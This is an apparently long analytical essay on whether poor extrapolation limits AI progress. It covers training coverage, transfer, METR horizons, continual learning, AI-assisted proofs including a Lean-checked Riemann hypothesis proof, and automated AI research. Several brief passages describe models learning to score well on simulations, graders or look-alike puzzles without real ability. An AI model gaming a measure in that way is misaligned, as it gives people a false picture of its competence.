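Other groups aim for breadth or volume. *Agent-World* (2026) classifies its environments under more than 2,000 detailed labels. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which agents deliberately break working systems to create repair tasks.

DeepSeek used standard algorithms for post-training and attributes "essentially all" of the gains from that stage to the scale, variety and verifiability of its tasks and environments. This is DeepSeek's assessment of its own work. Some of the tasks reproduce failures that DeepSeek's employees reported, so part of the gain may come from correcting known weaknesses one at a time.

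### A worked example of coverage

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that there are a million kinds of task, and that demand for each is proportional to 1/rank, so the second commonest kind comes up half as often as the commonest and the hundredth a hundredth as often. If a developer trains a model on the k commonest of N kinds, the share of demand it has practised is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N).

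The costs below assume 100 training tasks of each kind at $1,000 per task.

| Kinds practised | Share of all kinds | Share of demand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 52% | $100 million |
| 10,000 | 1% | 68% | $1 billion |
| 100,000 | 10% | 84% | $10 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | $100 billion |

The first 1,000 kinds of task cover more than half of demand, but after that, each further 16 percentage points requires covering ten times as many kinds in total. Jobs are also harder to cover than tasks. If a job consists of ten tasks drawn independently from this distribution, a model that has practised the kinds of task making up 84% of demand has practised every task in only 17% of jobs.

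The table assumes that practice at one kind of task does not help with any other. Suppose instead that a model has practised only the 1,000 commonest kinds but also succeeds at two-thirds of the demand for the rest. Its total is then

0.52 + 0.48 × 2/3 = 0.84,

the same as for a model that has practised 100,000 kinds without any transfer. Transfer on this scale would save $9.9 billion, but it would itself be generalization to kinds of task the model had never practised. So a developer can manage without much generalization only by paying for a very long list of tasks.

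Whether a superintelligence needs to be able to do rare tasks depends partly on whether one counts requests or kinds of task. A model that had practised 100,000 kinds would cover most of what people ask for but only a tenth of the kinds, which may fall short of the "nearly all domains" in Bostrom's definition. Rare tasks, such as designing a vaccine against a new virus, can also be unusually valuable.

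A discovery that nobody has made cannot be in the training data, but the work that leads to it may still consist largely of common tasks, such as reading papers, writing code and checking calculations. A model could have practised all of these and still not know which to combine, or which missing idea to look for. Wider training reduces how much a model doing research has to extrapolate, but whether it removes the need entirely depends on how much of discovery is recombining existing ideas and skills.

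### Transfer between tasks

Zeng and colleagues tested transfer directly by controlling which tasks their models practised. They built 400 environments by hand, each with one program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. In the sorting environment, for example, the model puts lists of numbers in order, and the lists get longer once it sorts at least 90% of them correctly. They set 50 environments aside and trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others.

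For all four models, training in more environments raised scores in the 50 unseen ones. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from variety rather than the number of problems. Training on all 400 environments also helped a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving on its previous data. Its average score over six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the old data raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation.

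These gains are modest, and the unseen environments came from the same collection of puzzles, algorithms and mathematics problems, so the results are little evidence of transfer to something like negotiation. There is some evidence of transfer in models that use software tools. *Agent World Model* (2026) built 1,000 synthetic environments of everyday situations and reports strong generalization on three benchmarks after training only in such environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that practice on synthetic tasks alone substantially improved results on three tests of tool use. But one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities than other tasks do.

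These results suggest that varied training can improve extrapolation as well as reduce the need for it. A model trained in one environment can succeed by learning tricks specific to it. With 256 environments, a method that works in many of them is simpler than separate tricks for each, and it is more likely to work in a new environment.

### Two scaling curves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of progress on longer tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an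 early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

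Both curves show rapid progress, but neither can show whether it came from wider coverage or from better generalization. Suppose a model makes mistakes that make it fail the task at a constant rate of r per hour of human work. It completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−rt), so its 50% horizon is about 0.69/r hours. A model that makes one such mistake every 10 hours has a horizon of about 7 hours, and halving the rate doubles the horizon to 14. The curve would rise equally whether developers halved the rate by adding practice at things the model used to get wrong or by making it better at things it has never practised.

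The index has the same ambiguity because developers often build practice tasks that resemble the benchmarks it is made of. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what each model practised. Zeng and colleagues knew this, but the leading companies don't publish it. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is harder to explain by coverage alone, though practice on imitations of its tasks may have contributed.

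### Uneven ability and missing records

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) thinks that models have become good at what they practise and little else. He points out that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law, and he attributes this unevenness to the training data. Mechanize spends a week of an engineer's time on each failure it observes, and Reed takes this as evidence that models now gain new abilities one by one.

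According to Reed, AI companies do not have the data to continue this for most work. The web contains the actual work of programming, but for raising money or negotiating with an armed group, it has plenty of commentary and advice and hardly any complete records of people doing it. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks a more efficient learner would not help, because there is almost no relevant data.

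Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Whether a product succeeds depends on what customers want, and they may reveal that only when someone offers it to them. A model trained in a simulated market could learn what scores well in the simulation instead of what customers want. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the bug fixes accepted by automatic graders on SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark. He concludes that AI has to learn most work by doing it in the real economy.

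One reader of Reed's essay replied that a model's ability may not grow smoothly with data. In an effect called "grokking", a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly starts to generalize after much more training. The same might happen on a larger scale, but the reader conceded that nobody knows how much data it would take.

A stronger reply is that developers have started collecting the missing records. DeepSeek's employees and partners use its models in their daily work and voluntarily return the records, and DeepSeek reconstructs the tools and situations where the models failed. This fits Reed's view that practice has to come from use, but it shows that collecting that practice can be partly automatic. Reed wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence of broad transfer from reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues had already found some transfer between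 related tasks, and Astra's results on unfamiliar games came four months after Reed wrote.

Reed expects superintelligence to take longer because the data has to come from the outside world, but he does not claim that it is impossible. His essay is about the present bottleneck, which he proposes is access to real work rather than extrapolation.

### What weights cannot store

A position paper from May 2026 argues that widening training has a limit in principle. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call it the "parameter coverage ceiling". Let f be a model with weights θ, let L measure the error of its answer to an input x whose correct answer is y, and let Θ contain every setting of the weights that its developers could reach in practice. The inputs the model could be made to handle within a tolerance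 ε are

R(Θ) = {x : some θ′ in Θ gives E[L(f_θ′(x), y)] ≤ ε}.

They argue that two kinds of input always lie outside this set. The first needs information missing from the training data, such as a private document or news from after pretraining. Adjusting the weights in response to the question doesn't help, because the question doesn't contain the missing fact. The second needs more exact calculation than the weights can carry out, such as multiplying very long numbers.

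An agent can get past the ceiling by searching for the document or running a calculator. By Wang and colleagues' definition, an agent must diagnose whether and how an input is unfamiliar, choose among several responses, use a resource outside the model, and check the result and try again if necessary. They state as a proposition that adding outside resources extends the set of inputs a system can handle, and acknowledge that this is true by construction.

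The claim about missing information is hard to dispute, but it applies equally to people, who cannot know what is in a letter they haven't read. The claim about calculation fits the results with long logical formulas, which recent models solved reliably only when they could run code. The argument, which Wang and colleagues call a sketch, is incomplete as a proof because it does not define exactly which weights are reachable "in practice".

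The coverage strategy can partly work around the ceiling on what a model can know, because a model that has practised finding answers need not be trained on every one. Looking things up, running programs and checking results are common tasks that many environments already train.

Diagnosing the error is the difficult part. A model that mistakenly subtracts five small kiwis from a total does not detect the mistake, so nothing prompts it to check. Checking also requires something to check against, which may not exist in frontier research.

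### How much data models need

In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), Patel defined one kind of intelligence as the ability to become competent in a field with little data. He doubted that developers had made much progress on this in recent years, and thought they had mostly widened and improved the training data. His view resembles Sutskever's claim that models generalize much worse than people.

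Language models train on far more text than a person could read. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 1.75 billion words in 20 years. At three-quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash processed nearly 20,000 times as much in pretraining. The comparison is rough, because people also learn from sight, touch and movement, and inherit a brain shaped by evolution.

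In a discussion that crescit_eundo (2026) started about the essay, a reader replied that human learning should be compared with learning from a prompt, not with pretraining. Learning from a prompt can work with a few examples or even one, and the reader said that models can pick up new programming languages this way. Another reply, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the gap but argues that it measures "the wrong loop", since the expensive process is the one that produces the model.

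The evidence for learning from prompts is mixed. Models did badly in rare programming languages even with a manual in the prompt, but the strongest agents did very well once they could run their programs freely. Astra also learned unfamiliar games with little practice. So a heavily trained model can learn some new tasks quickly, at least when it gets rapid feedback.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel asked why companies build environments to teach models how to use a web browser or Excel if AI that learns on the job like a person is close. One answer is that they can sell those skills now. Barnett and colleagues also regard training on many tasks as a bridge to later methods. Spending on these environments suggests that companies aren't relying on a humanlike learner to arrive soon, but it isn't evidence that one is impossible.

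### Learning that lasts after training

A model normally loses what it learns from a prompt when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones. A system with continual learning would retain what it learns from experience after training. It could learn a rare task when somebody first needed it, so its developers wouldn't have to anticipate every task.

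Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Richard Sutton thinks continual learning is essential. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student and Oak Lab co-founder, argue for a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. This is a good objection to trying to cover everything in advance, but a superintelligence would not need to cover everything. It only needs to greatly outperform people,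 who also know very little of the world.

There are two main ways to make learning last. If a system has weights θ and a store s of notes, skills and other saved information, an experience e can change either or both:

(θ, s) → (θ′, s′).

Most current agents keep θ fixed and change only s. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests how well this works, using agents that have fixed weights but can keep notes and skills. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, could revise each failed assignment once after feedback. It passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments.

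These totals do not show clear improvement with experience. A system that learned nothing and always had a 75% chance of passing the next assignment would pass 46% of assignments and complete 24% of tasks. Later assignments may be harder, which would hide some learning. Comparing the agent's results with and without its notes would measure the effect of experience more directly.

The alternative is to update the weights. Since 1989, researchers have known that training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that continued pretraining on text from after a model's cutoff need not cause this. Five of the six models tested also became more accurate on questions about earlier events. The experiment concerned new knowledge from large amounts of text, which is easier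 to supply than experience in an unfamiliar job.

Updating a model in use also changes the weights that its company tested for safety and reliability, so the test results may no longer apply. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this loss of certification is a bigger drawback than the computation required, and proposes a way for a model to keep learning without altering the file its developer released. The model's behaviour could still change, so it would need testing on any new tasks it learned.

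## Language models on unsolved mathematical problems

The training distribution cannot contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, however widely developers extend it. Open problems in mathematics therefore test the argument more directly than games or altered puzzles, and a computer can check a proof even when no human knows the answer in advance. In May 2026, a language model settled a fairly well-known conjecture. Six months later, a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

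### From private answers to open problems

The problems in FrontierMath, an original collection from Epoch AI, are close to open problems, but their writers know the answers. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. A corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has 43 problems and was released in June 2026 with an update that addressed errors in 42% of the whole collection. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new edition in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. This is strong evidence of skill at research-level mathematics, but on problems that people had already solved.

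The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of open problems of widely varying difficulty. One is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had resolved Erdős's conjecture on this problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model.

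One success is weak evidence of how often models succeed. Epoch AI's test on 68 Erdős problems, with a fixed budget, gives a better estimate, with two solutions, or about 3%. With a sample this small, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and a larger budget might have produced more solutions.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map if it changes areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) leaves every area unchanged, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. Several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A single counterexample is enough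 to refute such a conjecture, so a system that can try many candidates is well suited to disproving false ones.

### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems. One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with the speed at some point becoming infinite within a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to this problem. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses the announcement as a possible turning point for mathematics.

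OpenAI's agents had resolved the forced version of the problem, in which an external force acts on the fluid. The institute's official problem statement allows a smooth force in a proof of blow-up, so such a solution can meet its terms. But the forced version is easier because the prover can choose the force that helps most.

At almost the same time, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published forced blow-up results for three related sets of equations, including the Euler equations for frictionless fluids. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao traces their approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. This approach builds the flow in stages. Each stage adds a small, rapidly varying ripple, which the larger flow amplifies exponentially until the ripple dominates and the next stage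 begins. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time.

The earlier work needed a force that was not smooth, and Alpöge and Buckmaster made it smooth. Tao noted that their arguments contain significant AI input. However, humans had already published the central idea.

OpenAI's result came with a written proof and a formal proof, which a computer can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the two proofs do not correspond. A formal proof can be right even if it differs from the written one, but checking it then does not show whether the written argument works.

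On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed blow-up without any force, first for Euler and then for Navier–Stokes. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked these results by how well people understood them. The Euler result has a human-readable proof and a formal one. The 79-page Navier–Stokes paper is readable but depends on a numerical certificate that its authors had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. At the time of the announcement, nobody outside the team had checked it.

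### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Understanding AI reports that they contain 706 results, while a Quanta article summarized by Torres reports 377 and says most came from a single prompt. A person who writes only one prompt cannot steer the proof, so these results are better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance than the Navier–Stokes work is.

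OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent. This check did not show whether each one proves the theorem stated in its manuscript. In mid-November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, noted that many of the results had not yet gone through the standard tests for this.

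A model could solve several hundred problems and still have a low success rate, so the number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. At the success rate in Epoch's Erdős test, a model would need to attempt about 24,000 problems to solve 706. This comparison is only illustrative, because the models, budgets and problems were different.

### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. To measure how regularly they thin out, number theorists go through the powers of primes up to some limit X and add up a logarithm for each:

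ψ(X) = the sum of log p over all prime powers p, p², p³, … up to X.

For X = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the sum ψ(10) is 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.8. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, implies that ψ(X)/X approaches 1 as X grows, but it does not determine how much ψ(X) can differ from X.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error to the zeta function,

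ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

extended to complex numbers s, which have a real and an imaginary part. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, each zero of the function adds a wave to the error. If the zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows in proportion to X^β.

The Riemann hypothesis states that the real part β of every nontrivial zero is exactly 1/2. If it is true, the error is never much larger than √X, which is as small as it could be. For X equal to a trillion, √X is a million, while X^0.9 is about 63 billion. Mathematicians have confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros have real part 1/2, but there are infinitely many zeros, and one exception would disprove the hypothesis.

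The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions. These describe, for example, how evenly the primes are spread among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis is true.

### The failed attempt in August

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with little help beyond telling it to "keep going". Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 other copies of itself, according to Scientific American. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and Anthropic reported that Claude raised this bound to 67.2% as a by-product of its attempt.

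Even reaching 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because there could still be exceptions that make up a vanishingly small share of the infinitely many zeros. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches to a proof of the hypothesis.

### What Lean checked

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of both the classical and the generalized hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, without a readable paper. Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A language model estimates what is plausible, whereas the kernel checks only for gaps, regardless of how convincing or elegant the argument is.

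A formal proof can pass a proof checker and still be useless if the formal statement differs from the intended one. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. A definition with an unexpected feature like this could make a hard problem easy. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any formal proof written by AI. Torres points out that the checks on the Riemann proof closely match these questions.

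The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this human-written statement more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the task easier. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately checked the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to both sets of results.

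| Buzzard's question | Check on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Mathlib already contained the statement, as Loeffler and Stoll describe. |
| Does the code compile? | Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 modules without an error. |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Two tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement. It depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. |
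| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Independently written kernels also accepted the proof. |

On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement certifying the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their "full confidence" that it is correct. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The testers also ran the checks on an inert export of the code, so that nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

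The joint statement covers the classical hypothesis. Rubinstein's checks also cover the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is among the five theorems in Alpöge's code. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, rewritten with Claude. The next day Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted it. The remaining possible sources of error, such as a flaw shared by all the checkers, are remote.

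None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein has begun a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. Its 265-page second draft reduces the classical hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements and proves none of them outright. Many reports repeated Alpöge's claim that a written proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, but he later called that claim a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

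No complete readable proof had appeared in a journal by early December. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, whose rules predate such AI. The rules ordinarily require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

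The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. He used it on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, number systems with only finitely many elements. The analogue comes down to counting the points on a curve. Stepanov's method finds a polynomial, not zero everywhere, that has a repeated zero at each point. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then

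N × m ≤ D.

With degree D = 1,000 and multiplicity m = 10, there can be at most 100 points. The bound improves as m grows relative to D.

Repeated zeros of a polynomial are easy to recognize with calculus because the derivative is zero there too. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no derivative in this sense, so the obvious substitute for a repeated zero is divisibility by a high power of a prime. If a positive whole number is divisible by the m-th power of every prime on a list, its logarithm must be at least m times the sum of the logarithms of those primes. A small number with this property would therefore limit how many primes the list can contain. The difficulty is constructing a number that is divisible by such high powers and still small enough to give a useful limit.

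*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a note by Alpöge. The note's timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result called the "Stepanov determinant". Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combining two very different ideas from a simplified problem, and that he guided them to the right analogous situation. The ideas then "led us to examine chaining theta lifts". A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another in a different setting. Each lift in the chain acts as one extra unit of multiplicity.

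Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain of √X lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X. News reports have treated the chain itself as Alpöge's contribution, but his use of "us" makes it unclear who first thought of it. He says that there were tens of comparable steps and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

A simplified calculation shows what √X achieves. Suppose that a chain of m lifts multiplies the error R in the count of primes by m, while the cost of building the chain is X + m², ignoring constants and logarithms. Then m × R can be at most X + m², so

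R ≤ X/m + m.

If X is a million, a chain of 10 lifts limits the error to about 100,000, and so does a chain of 100,000 lifts. A chain of 1,000 limits it to 2,000. The best length is always √X, which gives an error of about 2√X, roughly the size the Riemann hypothesis requires. Once the problem is set up this way, the length is almost forced, and Alpöge himself asks what else it could have been. The hard part was recognizing that such a chain might work at all and then controlling the error it adds.

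Work on the proof lasted about six weeks. On 20 October Alpöge was still trying various methods, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several of them, and the generalized hypothesis followed the next day. Unlike the failed August attempt, this one had an expert choosing the direction and could draw on OpenAI's October result. The model may also have been stronger, so comparing the two attempts cannot show how much each factor contributed.

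### The case for a new idea

Generations of number theorists knew Stepanov's argument and wanted an equivalent for whole numbers. Theta lifts were also known, but nobody had used a chain of √X of them to imitate multiplicity. If this combination had been obvious, some specialist would probably have tried it. Alpöge predicted that this one step would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

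The proof also surprised experts. According to Understanding AI, Tao had said in March that proving the hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. More recently, he had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035. Claude itself put the probability of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. However, surprise is weak evidence of novelty, because people can also be surprised by how much known methods can achieve.

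When mathematicians call a step new, they usually mean that it changes how they see the problem. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates asked whether the proof was mathematics' "Move 37", after the AlphaGo move that human players first considered a mistake and later admired. AlphaGo's developers could record how the network rated that move before and after search. An equivalent record for the Riemann proof would show whether Claude rated the chain of steps highly from the start or reached it after many failures.

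### The case for recombination

The number theorist Filippo Nuccio commented that the proof basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it used much of the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and symmetry, along with modern arithmetic geometry. A model's wide reading is a clear advantage here.

An analysis of the code supports this view. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, only 6.6% of the code belongs to the final argument, while the rest builds the tools the argument needs, including established theories that Lean's library lacked. Claude can build known theory in Lean on a large scale. In a separate project, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents formalize the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. But 6.6% of the original code is still more than a million lines, which could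 contain many new ideas.

Alpöge's guidance may have mattered most. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Choosing the toy setting and recognizing its counterpart among automorphic forms ruled out most of the wrong directions. The AI then searched the remaining directions, where good ideas were unusually common.

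Lean also allowed Claude to be wrong often because, as in Go, the system could reject a bad attempt without an expert's judgement. But Lean does not supply ideas, and a million random combinations of theorems would almost certainly contain no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The 650 failures in August show that a perfect verifier is not enough when every attempt takes a wrong approach.

### What follows for the argument

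Both readings are a problem for the view that extrapolation is the bottleneck. If Claude had a new idea of the demanding kind, then premise 4, that present methods extrapolate poorly, is too strong, at least for mathematics. If Claude only recombined known ideas, then recombination was enough to do something no human had done, and premise 3 fails in its demanding sense. Tao had allowed for this in March, when he gave a new connection between known areas as one of two ways to prove the hypothesis.

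The argument holds fully only if Alpöge supplied whatever required extrapolation. He may have, since according to his note he provided the setting and Claude a large share of the steps that followed, but that does not fit his description of being left behind. The same explanation would be hard to apply to OpenAI's October results, where most of the proofs came from one prompt. Those problems were less famous, though, and some may have needed only routine methods that nobody had bothered to try.

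Sceptics can fairly reply that the proof is consistent with the *ARC-AGI-3* paper's claim that reasoning models need a familiar subject and a verifier, since number theory in Lean offers both. What mathematicians find in the proof will determine whether it is also an example of the "paradigm-shifting innovation" that the paper described as well out of reach.

Others drew much broader conclusions. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is close, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, thought the methods should generalize to anything one can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Understanding AI, however, raised the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The proof cannot settle this disagreement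 because it comes from only one field.

### Evidence that would decide between the readings

A readable proof would help most, because mathematicians could then trace each step to earlier work and see whether the chain of lifts follows a pattern already present in a neighbouring field. Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, says that at present "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The shortened code makes the steps easier to trace but may mislead historians, because Sernau's team replaced some of the original arguments with different ones.

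The records of Alpöge's sessions with Claude could show who proposed the chain, what was in Claude's prompt at the time and how many other constructions Claude tried first. Claude probably had a good sense of where to look if it suggested √X lifts after a few attempts, but relied more on search if it failed thousands of times first.

Anthropic could also repeat the project with a frozen copy of the model, since later training data may include the proof. One run could leave out Alpöge's choice of setting, another could leave out OpenAI's October result, and a third could withhold Lean until the end. If the model found the chain without Alpöge's setting, it would at least have made the recombination itself, but if it succeeded only with that setting, Alpöge would deserve more of the credit.

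Repeating one famous success would be little evidence about other problems. Researchers could instead fix a list of open problems in advance, rank them by distance from existing methods, and publish every attempt. The results would show whether success falls steadily with that distance or stops where a new concept is needed. Epoch's 68 Erdős problems are a small step in this direction, but two successes are too few to show a pattern.

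## AI systems that do AI research

A language model that can help prove a theorem may also be able to help design its successor. This is the basis of the objection that systems which extrapolate poorly could still build ones that extrapolate well. A superintelligence may have to handle situations unlike any in its training data, but the systems that build it might only have to write code, run experiments and keep the changes that raise a score.

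The objection distinguishes a superintelligence from the process of developing it. Premises 1 to 3 of the argument are about the superintelligence itself, but the conclusion that extrapolation is the bottleneck is about developing it.

### What the route requires

Evolution shows that a process can produce abilities it doesn't have itself. Natural selection cannot reason, yet it produced human brains by keeping variations that helped animals survive and reproduce. But this took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of trials, and AI labs need a faster method.

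Automated trial and error can find a better way of training models only if an agent proposes it, a test rewards it, and the laboratory can afford to run that test on every candidate. A suitable test is hard to find. Agents could raise a model's score on unfamiliar puzzles just by training it on similar ones, as developers may have done for the ARC-AGI tests, without making it generalize any better.

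People can also supply the new ideas that agents lack. If a human researcher thinks of a new training method and agents build and test it in days instead of months, research speeds up even though the agents never have a new idea. This route still depends on extrapolation by people, and its speed depends on how often they have good ideas and how well they can judge the agents' results.

Fully automated research gets no help from human researchers. Agents that recombine published ideas well could find the missing method if it is a new combination of those ideas. But if the method needs a concept that nobody has had, the agents would already need some of the ability they are trying to create.

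### Which parts of AI research are routine

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and engineering plans, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Building and running are the most routine phases, since an engineer usually knows what the code should do and soon finds out whether it works. Deciding is the least routine, because no program can check a choice of research direction and it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

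Agents are already good at much of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that asks a model to rerun the work behind a published paper and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Searching for better settings or faster code also suits agents, because a computer can score every attempt. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to programs and an evolutionary search keeps the best. Its discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

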